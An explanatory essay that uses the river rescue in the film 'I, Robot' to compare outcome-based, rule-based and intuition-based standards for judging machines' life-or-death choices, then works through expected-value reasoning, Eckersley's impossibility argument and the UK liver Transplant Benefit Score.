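# Judging an autonomous system's life-or-death choices by outcomes, by rules or by intuition

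## The river rescue in "I, Robot" and three standards for judging it

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions without human direction, and some of those actions decide who lives. A rescue robot that can reach only one of two drowning people must leave the other to die. People who judge its choice may ask how much good it did or could do, whether it respected people's rights and the robot's duties, or whether it simply seems wrong. Philosophers developed these standards for human conduct long before anyone could build such a machine. In a scene from the 2004 film "I, Robot", the standards conflict in a case simple enough to analyze.

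### Two cars in a river

Alex Proyas directed the film, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *I, Robot* lists Isaac Asimov's 1950 story collection as its basis. The film's hero, the police detective Del Spooner, hates robots because of a crash that threw his car and another, carrying a girl named Sarah, into a river. A passing robot, an NS-4 according to IMDb, could save only one of them, so it saved Spooner and Sarah died. As The Daily Beast retells the scene, Spooner had screamed at the robot to save the girl, but it chose him because it calculated that he had a 45% chance of survival and she had 11%.

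Spooner accepts that this was "the logical choice". *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’* (Grau, 2010) quotes his complaint that the girl "was somebody's baby" and that "11% is more than enough – a human being would have known that". An 11% chance is plainly reason enough to try when nobody else needs help. But trying to save the girl meant giving up a better chance of saving Spooner, so he must mean something stronger. He may think that once a child has any real chance, the comparison with an adult's chance stops mattering, or that the robot should never have made the comparison.

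The robots in the film operate under laws that Asimov devised for his stories. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law, as worded in Brock University's *I, Robot*, requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. These laws do not determine whom the robot should save from the river. Saving either person means letting the other come to harm, so the robot cannot fully comply with the First Law. Spooner ordered it to save the girl, but obeying meant leaving him to drown, so the order conflicted with the First Law and the robot had no duty to obey it. An order to save Spooner would have fallen under the same exception, because the girl would have been left behind. The robot therefore needed another rule for choosing, and it saved the person with the higher estimated chance of survival.

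The Daily Beast explains the rescue with a "zeroth law", under which a robot protects humanity as a whole and may harm an individual to do so. This explanation is doubtful, because humanity was not at stake in the river and comparing the two people's chances of survival accounts for everything the robot did.

A laboratory test shows what can happen when a machine must rescue others but has no workable way to choose between them. According to The Daily Beast, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory programmed a robot to protect other robots that stood in for humans. The robot pushed a stand-in out of the way when one headed for danger, but when two were in danger at once, it failed to decide between them 42% of the time and let both "die".

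Few systems in use today face a choice as simple as the one in the film, where the robot can rescue only one of two people and has a survival chance for each. The closest real cases are slower and involve many more people. In the United Kingdom, for example, a computed score ranks patients waiting for a donated liver.

### Three standards and their first verdicts

The outcome-based standard is consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes makes an act right or wrong. Consequentialists must first specify which outcomes are good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes how widely their answers differ. Utilitarians count welfare, which they may define as pleasure, happiness or the satisfaction of desires. Other consequentialists also care how a good is distributed among people, and some treat respect for rights as one of the goods to maximise.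 In the simplest version, a consequentialist judging the river rescue would count only lives and favour saving Spooner, if the robot's figures were correct. A consequentialist who also counts the years each person has left may reach a different answer.

The main rule-based standard is deontology, the view that some duties, rights or prohibitions bind even when breaking them would give a better outcome. Deontologists call such prohibitions constraints. Many deontologists also distinguish killing from failing to save. In the encyclopedia's example, holding a baby's head under water until it drowns is killing, while walking past a baby who lies face down in a puddle is failing to prevent a death. Walking past may still be very wrong, but it breaks a different duty. Deontologists also recognise special obligations, such as a parent's to a child, which other people do not share.

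The robot killed nobody and had no special tie to either victim, so a first deontological verdict is that it was permitted to rescue either one, unless another rule applied, such as one that puts children first. Spooner's remark about "somebody's baby" doesn't fit this reasoning well, because neither he nor the robot was the girl's father. Most people would have allowed her father, had he been on the riverbank, to go to her and leave the stranger with better odds.

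Rule consequentialism, a hybrid of these two views, holds that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for such indirect views in its definition of consequentialism, since the consequences that matter may be those of a general rule rather than of the single act. Judging the river rescue this way requires comparing the rules that rescue robots might follow. If lives are what count, and a rule of going to the person with the better chance of survival would save the most lives over many accidents, the robot did right. The answer could change if people would only accept rescue robots that put children first.

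The intuition-based standard judges the robot's choice by moral intuition, a judgement about a case that seems true without being inferred from a theory. Spooner's intuition is that the robot should have saved the girl, and his only argument is that a human being would have known that. Anyone who shares his intuition would at first judge against the robot, but not everyone shares it. The Daily Beast asks whether humans really would have chosen the girl, and the fan wiki Tropedia's *I, Robot (film)* compares the robot's choice to triage, the sorting of casualties by rescue workers and field medics.

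Consequentialists and deontologists each try to explain what makes a rescue right, whereas an intuition is usually evidence that a rescue was right or wrong, and it can support either explanation.

### What makes a choice right and how a machine chooses

In his anger at the calculation, Spooner mixes two questions. One is about the criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone consults it when choosing. The other is about the decision procedure, which is the method an agent or machine uses to choose. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) argued that a family of objections to utilitarianism failed because the critics had confused the two.

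The objections were aimed at act utilitarianism, which holds that a particular act is right if no alternative would contribute more good. Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, a Polish version of the paper, discusses three forms of the objection. One, a practical objection, is that a bystander who sits down to compare the benefits of helping and not helping a drowning man has in effect decided not to help. Another is that calculating is itself an act, so a consistent utilitarian must first calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end.

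In the remaining form, the test is what would happen if everybody reasoned this way. It builds on the philosopher R. B. Brandt's example of a Frenchman in wartime England who considers heating his room to 70°F although the government has asked for a limit of 50°F. He reasons that most people will comply and that one man's gas and electricity will not affect the war, but if everyone in the country reasoned as he does, it would lose the war.

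Bales thought that the objections might well discredit a method of deciding but did not show that the criterion was false. A person can believe that the right act is the one with the best results and also believe that estimating results on the spot is a poor way to find it. Bales compared this to physics, where someone in a burning building who stops to work out from his body mass whether he would survive a jump will die in the flames, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws are useless. People could also still use the criterion to test their rules of thumb and public policies.

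Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, named the two ideas separately. Subjective consequentialism is a way of deciding in which the agent, at every choice, tries to determine which act would most promote the good and then tries to do it. Objective consequentialism is a criterion by which the right act is the available one that would in fact most promote the good, however the agent chose it. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" aims to live by the objective criterion and uses whatever ways of thinking serve it best.

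Railton's simplest example is emergencies, some of which unfold so fast that the best outcome requires acting without deliberation. People therefore have reason to develop a habit of helping promptly. The habit will sometimes lead a rescuer to do something worse than a moment's thought would have suggested. Railton holds that such an act is wrong even though the habit may still be the best one to have. He also imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people fail to reason as Kant, the theorist of duty, would have them reason. Consequentialists in that world would have good reason to become Kantians, because doing so would reduce the punishment.

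The same separation holds for machines. Suppose a law on rescue requires robots to calculate each victim's chance of survival and go to the one with the highest. A deontologist could approve of a robot that did this because it was obeying a legitimate rule, with the calculation only its means of obeying. Now suppose designers find that people drown while robots take measurements, so they program a robot to go straight to the nearest person. This robot calculates nothing, yet its rule is justified entirely by results. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should in general prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate. An onlooker who sees only that a robot calculated, or that it followed a rule, cannot tell which standard justifies its choice.

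Some of Railton's reasons for avoiding calculation apply to machines better than others. In his emergencies, acting from habit is better because people think slowly, which isn't a problem for a robot that can finish its arithmetic in milliseconds. He also points out that human perception and reasoning are prone to error and bias. A robot with poor sensors or poor data has a similar problem, however fast it calculates.

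### What "the wrong person" can mean

The charge that the robot saved the wrong person has at least five possible meanings, and different evidence bears on each.

The charge against the robot may mean that trying to save the girl would have had a better result. Since Spooner survived, this is true only if the girl would have survived a rescue attempt and her survival would have been the better result. Nobody can know whether she would have lived. By the robot's estimate, an attempt to save her had an 89% chance of failing, and if it had failed, Spooner would probably have died too.

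Alternatively, the robot's probabilities may have been wrong. Robotics Through Science Fiction (2018), a blog by the head of a robotics lab, reports that at a preview of the film one of the lab's students asked, with an expletive, how the robot would know that. An estimate of this kind would depend on age, physical condition, type of injury and the details of the crash, and the robot had to make it for two people in submerged cars. If the true chances were the other way round, the robot picked the wrong person even by its own standard. A small error would not make the choice wrong by that standard. If the true figures had been 40% and 15%, Spooner would still have had the better chance.

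Someone who accepts the figures can still object to the robot's goal. The robot compared only chances of survival, ignoring how long each person might live afterwards and who would grieve for them. Grau thinks it is a bit of a stretch to read Spooner's complaint this way, but he doesn't find the objection ridiculous. Whether counting these things would change the choice depends on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. A consequentialist can also make this objection, since someone can agree that the robot should have counted something and still dispute what it counted.

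A deontologist is more likely to say that a rule gave the girl the stronger claim, regardless of how her chance of survival compared with Spooner's. A duty to put children first would give her that claim. Spooner's shout might too, because he was her only rival for the rescue and he asked the robot to take her. His words would then matter less as an order under the Second Law than as a decision to give up his own claim. Anyone who relies on such a rule has to say when it applies, for example whether it would still hold if the girl's chance were 1%, or if a bystander had shouted the order and Spooner had kept silent.

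Finally, the robot's choice may have been correct but made without a moral reason. Spooner dismisses robots as "lights and clockwork", and Grau thinks his real grievance is that the robot calculated at all. That complaint would apply whichever person the robot saved. If the girl had had a 45% chance of survival and Spooner 11%, the same comparison would have led the robot to save her, as Spooner demanded. If the lack of a moral reason was the fault in the actual rescue, it would have been a fault in that one too.

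## Choosing by expected outcome

A machine that judges its options by their outcomes must choose before it knows what the outcomes will be. The usual solution is to compare expected values. In *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020) grant that an action's actual results may be what matters in the end, but point out that anyone making a decision can rely only on predictions based on the evidence.

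### The calculation at the river

The robot first lists the actions open to it and the possible results of each. It estimates how probable each result is and gives each a value. Then it multiplies each value by its probability, adds up the products for each action and takes the action with the largest total. In symbols, the expected value of an action *a* is

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of result *o* if the robot does *a*, and V(*o*) is the value of that result.

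At the river the robot can go to Spooner, go to the girl or do nothing. Suppose for now that anyone it leaves behind will drown, and that the only thing of value is a life saved, which counts as 1. Going to Spooner scores (0.45 × 1) + (0.55 × 0) = 0.45 expected lives. Going to the girl scores 0.11, and doing nothing scores 0. The robot therefore goes to Spooner.

The figure of 0.45 people saved is an average. In 100 accidents with these odds, robots would save about 45 people if they went to the person in Spooner's position and about 11 if they went to the other. Savulescu and colleagues make the same point about two patients who need the same ventilator. If one kind of patient has a 90% chance of recovery and the other 10%, doctors who treat the first kind will save nine people instead of one for every ten they treat.

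Choosing by expected outcome can go wrong if the list of options is incomplete. In the four weeks that one patient needs a ventilator, four others could each have used it for a week, so doctors who compare only two patients at a time may overlook three deaths. A rescue robot at a flood would likewise have to compare whole sequences of rescues, because a quick rescue might leave time for another.

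The probabilities are a bigger worry. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines that use organ-failure scores to the records of 40,439 intensive-care admissions in the United States, all of patients who had received ventilators. New York State's guideline put 9% of the admissions in the lowest priority group and the other guideline put 4% there, but only 1.6% were in the lowest group under both. Of the patients ranked lowest, 39% under New York's guideline and 56% under the other survived to leave hospital. These guidelines rank patients and don't claim to state exact chances, but a hospital that followed either would have refused ventilators to many people who survived with one. A robot looking at two submerged cars is unlikely to predict survival better than doctors with hospital records.

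### What to count

The formula doesn't specify the values, so a consequentialist has to supply them. If each life counts as 1, rescuing a child and rescuing a very old man are equally good results. Savulescu and colleagues think utilitarians should care how long a benefit lasts, so a treatment that keeps someone alive longer is better, other things being equal.

Counting years of life helps the girl, but not enough to change the robot's choice. If she would live Y₁ more years after a rescue and Spooner would live Y₂, the robot should go to her only if 0.11 × Y₁ is greater than 0.45 × Y₂. She would need more than about 4.09 times as many remaining years as he has (0.45 / 0.11 ≈ 4.09). If he has 40 years left, she would need about 164. If she has 70, his score is 0.45 × 40 = 18.0 expected years and hers is 0.11 × 70 = 7.7, so the robot still saves him.

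If the man were 80, the robot would go to the girl instead, although her chance of survival was still 11%. Savulescu and colleagues put average life expectancy at that age at nine years, so with the same 45% chance of survival he would score only 4.05. They deny that this is unfair discrimination by age, since age serves only as a rough measure of how long the benefit will last. If an illness meant that the younger of two patients would die sooner, the same reasoning would favour the older one.

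Spooner may have been thinking of more than years of life. Grau considers a reading in which the robot erred like a poker player who ignores the pot odds, which compare the possible winnings with the cost of a bet. A bet that will probably lose can still be worth making if the winnings are large enough. On this reading, the value of saving the girl includes a child's capacity for joy and the grief her friends and family would be spared, whereas Spooner is gloomy and has few friends and one elderly grandmother.

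If Spooner has 40 years left and the girl has 70, her survival would have to be worth about 94 years of life on top of her own 70 before the robot should go to her. This assumes, in the girl's favor, that nobody would miss Spooner. A large family's grief might be that bad, but the robot would have to know a good deal about two strangers to judge that.

Each of these additions is also disputed on principle. Quality of life is usually included through the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which weights each year by how good it is for the person living it. If someone rated Spooner's future years at less than 43% of the girl's, for instance because of a severe disability, saving the girl would produce more QALYs. Many people object to letting a disability lower the value of saving someone's life. In March 2020, after reports that some American states' pandemic plans would deny ventilators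 to people above a certain age or with conditions such as severe dementia, the civil rights office of the US health department said that hospitals should not deny care on the basis of "assessments of quality of life" or a person's relative "worth" when these rested on disability or age. Savulescu and colleagues point out that a utilitarian might agree, because a rule against discrimination might do more good overall, even though ignoring disability could lead to the death of someone who would have gained more from a ventilator.

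Counting dependants and grief has a similar drawback, because it makes a person's claim to rescue depend on how many others love or need them. An orphan with no friends would count for less than a popular child of the same age. Adding up many small losses is also a problem. Savulescu and colleagues compare 100 episodes of very mild pain, spread over 100 lives, with one episode of excruciating pain 75 times as intense. A standard utilitarian sum makes the 100 mild pains worse, which they find implausible. If the robot adds up grief in the same way, the mild sadness of enough strangers could outweigh a life. Some philosophers reject such sums entirely because they think different people's gains and losses don't combine as one person's do.

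A designer can avoid some of these disputes by adding criteria only when they are needed. The procedure for ventilators in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* starts with patients who have the best chance of surviving and need the shortest treatment. A hospital with enough ventilators for everyone who has at least a moderate chance of surviving does not need to consider life expectancy or quality of life. The robot at the river has no spare capacity, but a fleet of rescue robots might have enough on most days to avoid using further criteria.

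### The difference that help makes

So far the calculation has assumed that the person left behind will drown. If that person might survive without help, the right number to compare is the marginal benefit of rescue, which is a person's chance of survival with help minus the chance without it. The chance of survival after a rescue overstates the benefit because it includes the chance that the person would have survived anyway.

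Suppose that Spooner had a 40% chance of getting out alone and the girl had none (both figures are invented). Helping Spooner would raise his chance from 40% to 45%, a marginal benefit of 0.05, while helping the girl would raise hers from 0 to 11%, a marginal benefit of 0.11. The robot should then help the girl instead of Spooner, because its help would make a larger difference to her chance of survival.

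The full formula gives the same answer if the robot includes both people in every result. If it goes to Spooner, the expected number of survivors is 0.45 + 0 = 0.45. If it goes to the girl, the number is 0.40 + 0.11 = 0.51. The film's robot compared 45% with 11%, which is a sound shortcut only when neither person can survive unaided. If the girl has no chance unaided, this shortcut leads to the wrong choice whenever Spooner's unaided chance is above 34%. If the robot counted years instead of survivors, with the same 40 and 70 as before, that threshold would fall to about 26%.

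This matters for Spooner's complaint because a robot that rescued the stronger swimmer for being more likely to be alive afterwards would be making an error by its own standard. It would be ignoring his chance of surviving without help, and it would repeatedly make that error against children. The nine-to-one comparison of ventilator patients likewise assumes that neither kind of patient would recover without the machine.

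Doctors already reason in terms of marginal benefit. Under the *Israeli Position Paper*, guidance for hospitals in the COVID-19 pandemic, they are supposed to compare a patient's expected outcome with a ventilator or an intensive-care bed to that patient's expected outcome on an ordinary ward. The difference is the benefit to that patient, which they then compare with the benefit to another patient. The British score for donated livers uses a formula to make a similar comparison.

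A person's chance of surviving without help is often harder to estimate than their chance with it. Hospitals have many records of patients who received ventilators, but far fewer of similar patients who needed one and went without. A robot's designers would have the same gap in their data, since accidents in which a robot was present but did not help would be rare.

### The case for machines that calculate

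Some writers think this standard suits machines better than it suits people. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, argues that consequentialism is the most plausible foundation for the ethics of an artificial moral agent, by which he means a machine that must itself decide how to behave among people. Consequentialism can be written as an algorithm, and a computer does the arithmetic more reliably than a person. A machine can also be more impartial than a person, and will treat like cases alike.

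In Della Foresta's example, two self-driving cars that can communicate are side by side on a crowded motorway. Car A has five occupants and car B has one. A third car, with a human driver, swerves towards A. Whether A does nothing, brakes or accelerates, Della Foresta expects more than five people to be harmed. But if B drives off the road, A can move into the empty lane, and perhaps only B's occupant will be harmed. Two consequentialist cars would do this. If B's maker had instead promised customers that the car would always protect its occupants, B would stay put and more people would be hurt. Della Foresta concludes that the best results depend on all such machines sharing the same impartial standard.

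He admits that the example leaves out probabilities, and many people would object to B sacrificing its passenger whatever the calculation showed. But the example does show the advantage he cares about most, that a machine following this standard can always reach a decision. He rejects a Kantian system of duties mainly because it has no way to rank two duties that conflict. Asimov's First Law has this defect in the river example, and the laboratory robot in Bristol had the same problem. A machine that stops working when its rules conflict may do more harm than one with a crude way of choosing.

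Della Foresta overstates the point when he says that there is always an unambiguous right action, since two people with equal chances of survival produce a tie. More seriously, he doesn't say which version of consequentialism the machine should use, and in the river case that choice determines whom it rescues. If the other car held a man of 80, a machine that counted lives and one that counted years of life would reach unambiguous but different answers.

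The standard can also be more exact than people want. *Which factors should be included in triage?*, a British survey, asked whether to take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with a slightly better chance of survival. When the chances were 49% and 51%, 34% of respondents favoured the patient with the better chance and 37% would have tossed a coin. A machine that maximised expected lives saved would always choose the patient with the better chance, though its designers might prefer a coin toss if they thought its estimates could be off by two points or more.

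Critics also object that a consequentialist machine would need to know almost everything, since an action's effects spread without limit. Della Foresta replies that the machine only has to do as well as humans, who manage to act for the best without being omniscient. Like them, it could use shortcuts, such as attending to its immediate surroundings and giving little weight to the distant future. The reply is reasonable, but heavily discounting the future would remove most of the girl's advantage over the other person in the river, because that advantage lies mostly in years she would live decades from now.

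Another argument for choosing by expected outcome is that it opens the system's values to scrutiny. A designer who writes those values into a formula has to state how much a year of life is worth and whether disability matters, and other people can read and contest what the designer chose. Savulescu and colleagues don't claim that utilitarianism is the whole of ethics, but they recommend working out the utilitarian answer even to people who will reject it, because it shows how much well-being they would give up to follow their other values.

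Choosing by expected outcome can put some groups at a large disadvantage over many cases. *Simulation of the mortality after different ex ante (secondary) and ex post (tertiary) triage methods* modelled intensive-care units that kept choosing patients by their probability of survival, even if that meant moving out people already under treatment. Mortality in intensive care fell, both overall and within separate groups of patients. But the method turned away or discharged a disproportionate number of people with disabilities or existing illnesses, because their expected risk of death was higher. Anyone who cares about who gets a bed, as well as how many patients die in intensive care, has to decide how much of the reduction in mortality to give up.

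### Eckersley's argument against a single score

All these proposals assume that there is a correct way to score outcomes, even if people disagree about what it is. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that high-stakes systems should not have a single score of this kind. He thinks self-driving cars will hardly ever face a clear choice between victims, and is more concerned with systems designed to make decisions about people's welfare, such as autonomous weapons and software that helps allocate medical care.

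His argument relies on impossibility theorems, which are proofs that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy a certain set of attractive principles all at once. The simplest one that he presents comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Imagine a scale of welfare on which 100 is an excellent life and anything above 0 is worth living, and compare four populations:

- **Small:** a million people, all at 100.
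- **Mixed:** the same million, now at 101, and a vast crowd of extra people at 1.
- **Level:** as many people as in Mixed, all at 2.
- **Improved:** as many people as in Level, all at 3.

Mixed is no worse than Small, because the original million are better off and the extra people have lives worth living. If there are enough extra people, anyone who cares about equality should think Level is at least as good as Mixed. Improved is better than Level, since everybody in it is better off. So Improved is better than Small. Yet most people also believe that some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members all have lives barely worth living. If Small is such a population of excellent lives, it is at least as good as Improved, which contradicts the previous result.

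A utility function gives every outcome a number, so its ranking of outcomes can't be circular. It must therefore violate at least one of the four principles. Eckersley says that this also applies to QALYs and to the monetary value that American regulators put on a statistical life. A machine that learns its values from human judgements will violate at least one of the principles too if it ends up with a complete ranking.

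His remedy is to build uncertainty into the machine's objective. One way is to let the machine treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. He proves that escaping a circle of this kind requires leaving at least two comparisons open. The other way is to give the machine probabilities, such as a 70% probability that one outcome is better than another. But every complete ranking still breaks at least one principle in a circle of *n*, so the probabilities of breaking each principle add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be 1/*n* or higher. With the four principles above, the machine must accept at least a 25% chance of breaking at least one particular principle.

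### Replies for the consequentialist

A consequentialist can answer that the theorems don't apply at the river, because they concern choices that affect how many people will ever exist. In *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about the value of populations of different sizes, Greaves notes that the same difficulty doesn't arise when the population is fixed. Spooner and the girl both exist already. The robot can't bring about a vast crowd with lives barely worth living, and its two options can't form a circular ranking.

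This reply has a gap, because Greaves notes that choosing between saving the young, who might have children, and the old, who will not, can change the population. The robot avoids the theorems only if it scores the two people's own lives and ignores their possible descendants. Eckersley adds that small decisions can still violate principles people care about, and that a long chain of them can do serious damage. He also expects similar conflicts between goods such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. He cites proofs that some measures of fairness are incompatible, but for most of these goods the conflict is a conjecture.

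A consequentialist can accept the Repugnant Conclusion, which the theorems treat as absurd. It holds that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better, much larger population in which every life is barely worth living. Greaves observes that accepting this conclusion and its close relatives is one way to escape all the theorems, and that adding up total welfare violates none of their other principles. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *In Defence of Repugnance*, thinks the intuition against the conclusion is among the best candidates for revision, because several biases may distort it and the theories designed to avoid the conclusion have even stranger consequences.

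Few philosophers would go that far, but a view no longer has to reject the Repugnant Conclusion to be taken seriously. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), a statement with 29 signatories, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues agree that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it entails the conclusion. Some distrust intuitions about enormous numbers, and others point out that the huge population may never be a real option, so theories that disagree about it could still recommend the same policies. But *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) proves a theorem that replaces avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker and more convincing condition, so a consequentialist may have to accept more than the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley says it would be irresponsible to build such acceptance into a machine while people disagree so deeply, though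 he doesn't say it would be mistaken.

Turning to duties and rights wouldn't remove the problem, because if the theorems count against a consequentialist machine, they also count against most of its rivals. Greaves argues that any plausible moral theory must include some account of which outcomes are better, even if it also limits what people may do to bring them about. Some versions of the theorems are also stated in terms of what someone ought to choose, with no reference to better outcomes.

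Eckersley's proposal is more useful where reasonable measures disagree. If Spooner has 40 years left to live and the girl has 70, counting lives and counting years both favour him, so doubt about which to count makes no difference. With the man of 80 in his place, counting lives favours the man by 0.45 to 0.11, but counting years favours the girl by 7.7 to 4.05. A robot unsure which measure is right would then have reason to be unsure whom to save. Eckersley suggests that such a machine might take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a clear margin, and otherwise ask a human supervisor. He concedes that no way of acting under this kind of uncertainty is ideal. At the river, the robot has time to consult only the people in the cars, and both of them will drown if it does nothing while it waits.

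## The score that allocates donated livers in the United Kingdom

A computer in the United Kingdom makes a choice much like the robot's when a brain-dead donor's liver becomes available and several patients could use it. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation there, counted 781 people on the liver transplant list in its 2024/25 report. Since 20 March 2018, its National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked most adults on the list by a Transplant Benefit Score, which is the number of days of life a patient can expect to gain from the liver on offer.

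Under the old arrangements, the transplant centre local to the donor had the first offer and usually gave the liver to its sickest patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* (2018), a leaflet for patients, says doctors judged sickness by UKELD, a severity score based on four characteristics of the patient. The working group that planned the replacement had an outcome-based brief. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list.

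### Two predictions and a subtraction

When a liver becomes available, the computer excludes patients whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg and takes blood groups in a fixed order. It scores the remaining patients using 16 facts about each patient and six about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, blood test results, kidney support and, for cancer patients, the number and size of tumours. They don't include quality of life or dependants. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes. The score launched with 21 patient facts and seven donor facts, but the group that later revised it decided to keep only the statistically significant ones.

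Two statistical models turn these facts into survival curves, which give the probability that a patient is still alive at each moment over the next five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, calls them M1, for survival on the waiting list, and M2, for survival after a transplant with this particular liver. The score is the area between the two curves:

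TBS = ∫ S₂(t) dt − ∫ S₁(t) dt, with both integrals running from 0 to 5 years

Here S₁(t) is the probability of surviving to time *t* without a transplant, and S₂(t) is the probability with one. The area under each survival curve is the expected time alive within the five years, so the difference between the two areas is the expected time gained. M1 counts removal from the list because of worsening illness as a death, and M2 counts failure of the transplanted liver as a death.

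Each model starts from a baseline curve and multiplies the risk of death at every moment by a factor that depends on the patient. In the revised M2 for patients without cancer, the risk is 1.2 times as high for a hospital inpatient as for an otherwise identical outpatient. If the outpatient had an 80% chance of surviving five years, the inpatient would have a chance of 0.80 to the power of 1.2, or about 77%.

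The statisticians fitted the revised M1 to 8,393 registrations and M2 to 6,261 transplants, all from 2006 to 2016. As with ventilators, the data are thinner for patients who go untreated. Of 1,029 patients who registered in 2014/15, only 5% were still waiting after two years. Doctors had also tended to transplant the patients in most danger, so the records of those who stayed on the list made waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians gave some patients' records extra weight to correct for this. For the later years, the group agreed to use a baseline curve estimated partly from other registries.

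The correction may not have been enough. In the revised M1 for patients without cancer, inpatients had about half the risk of dying on the list that outpatients had, after adjusting for blood tests and other factors. Being ill enough to be in hospital is unlikely to lower that risk, so the figure probably reflects which inpatients were left on the list. The revised M2 is weak at predicting which of two transplanted patients without cancer will survive longer. It is right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

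### An invented example

The launch slides, NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, give sample scores of about 690 for a patient with one bile-duct disease, 304 for a patient with another and 764 for a patient with cancer. The slides don't show how these scores are calculated, so the figures below are invented. Two patients, aged 62 and 30, could both use the same liver.

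| Expected years of life | Patient aged 62 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Within five years, with the transplant | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Within five years, without it | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gain within five years | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| After the fifth year, with the transplant | 8 | 20 |
| After the fifth year, without it | 0 | 1 |
| Gain over a whole life | 11.5 | 20.9 |

The older patient scores 3.5 × 365, or about 1,278, and the younger one about 694. The liver therefore goes first to the older patient, although the younger one would gain nine more years from it over a lifetime. Even perfectly accurate predictions would produce the same order, because the score excludes any benefit after five years.

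### What clinicians still decide

The score sets the order of offers, and the surgeon of the patient at the top decides whether to accept. The transplant centre has 45 minutes to answer. A surgeon who thinks the liver unsuitable can decline it, but can't give it to another patient at the same hospital. If centres decline the liver for seven named patients in a row because of a problem with the donor or the organ, all centres get the offer at once and each may accept it for any suitable patient on its list. Centres also choose who receives livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, since the score doesn't apply to those livers. Doctors decide who joins the list and supply the test results that the computer uses.

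The scheme offers livers to several groups of patients before it uses the score. Patients likely to die within days come first, ranked by blood group and then waiting time. One matching run in ten, picked at random, goes to patients with less common conditions, such as familial amyloidosis, ranked by waiting time.

If a donor was under 45 and the liver meets some other conditions, surgeons can divide it and give the smaller part to a child. The scheme must offer such a liver for splitting unless a patient in certain higher-priority groups is waiting, and an adult's need for the whole organ can't stop a split that would help a suitable child. Under this rule, the girl in the river would usually not have had to compete with Spooner on points, but a 17-year-old of ordinary weight would, because the scheme treats patients who register at 17 or over as adults.

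### Deaths on the waiting list

Before the launch, statisticians simulated the year 2013, with 1,287 registrations and 629 donors, under three possible ranking rules and compared the results with what had happened.

| Who gets the liver first | Died or became too ill | Expected patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Actual arrangements in 2013 | 93 | 4,581 |
| Shortest survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
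| Longest survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Largest difference between the two | 48 | 5,262 |

The benefit score performed best, and the slides put the saving at 45 lives a year on the waiting list. But ranking by need alone prevented as many deaths and achieved nearly nine-tenths of the gain in patient-years. The benefit score's subtraction added only 75 years to the 5,187 achieved by need alone. The resulting total of 5,262 years, spread over 1,287 registrations, is only about 4.1 years each, so this measure could hardly reflect the decades that a young patient might gain.

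Judged by its own aims, the scheme did well in practice. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, compared registry data from before and after the launch. In the first two years, 68% of livers from brain-dead donors were offered according to the score. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplantation did not worsen. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the score from that of offering livers nationally, which began at the same time. Since the simulated ranking by need did almost as well, the score may account for only part of the improvement.

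### Older patients ahead of younger ones

The strongest evidence about age comes from researchers who calculated the score for patients of the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, combining their records with synthetic data. Of 2,093 patients assessed between 2002 and 2023, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the list. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had the same median severity, 56 on UKELD, but the median benefit score was 1,317 in the older group and 706 in the younger.

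Almost all of that gap comes from M1. The models predicted similar survival after a transplant, a median of 1,599 days for the older patients and 1,573 for the younger. Without a transplant, they predicted 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while still below the minimum severity for joining the list, whereas many younger patients had to be extremely ill to score that high. Allocation in the United States and in the Eurotransplant countries of continental Europe did not favour either age group.

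Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes his remark. The Edinburgh results do not go quite as far, since younger patients could still get priority at the highest levels of severity.

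It is quite possible that M1 is wrong about younger patients, and if so, the score fails by its own standard. A prediction of 861 days extends beyond two years, where the waiting-list data are thin, and the researchers warned that short follow-up and biased data might make the predictions inaccurate. If M1 is right, younger patients can wait longer, and the scheme is doing what its designers intended. It has moved livers from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list have become equal across the age range. Someone who wants everyone on the list to have the same chance of living until a transplant could call that fairer.

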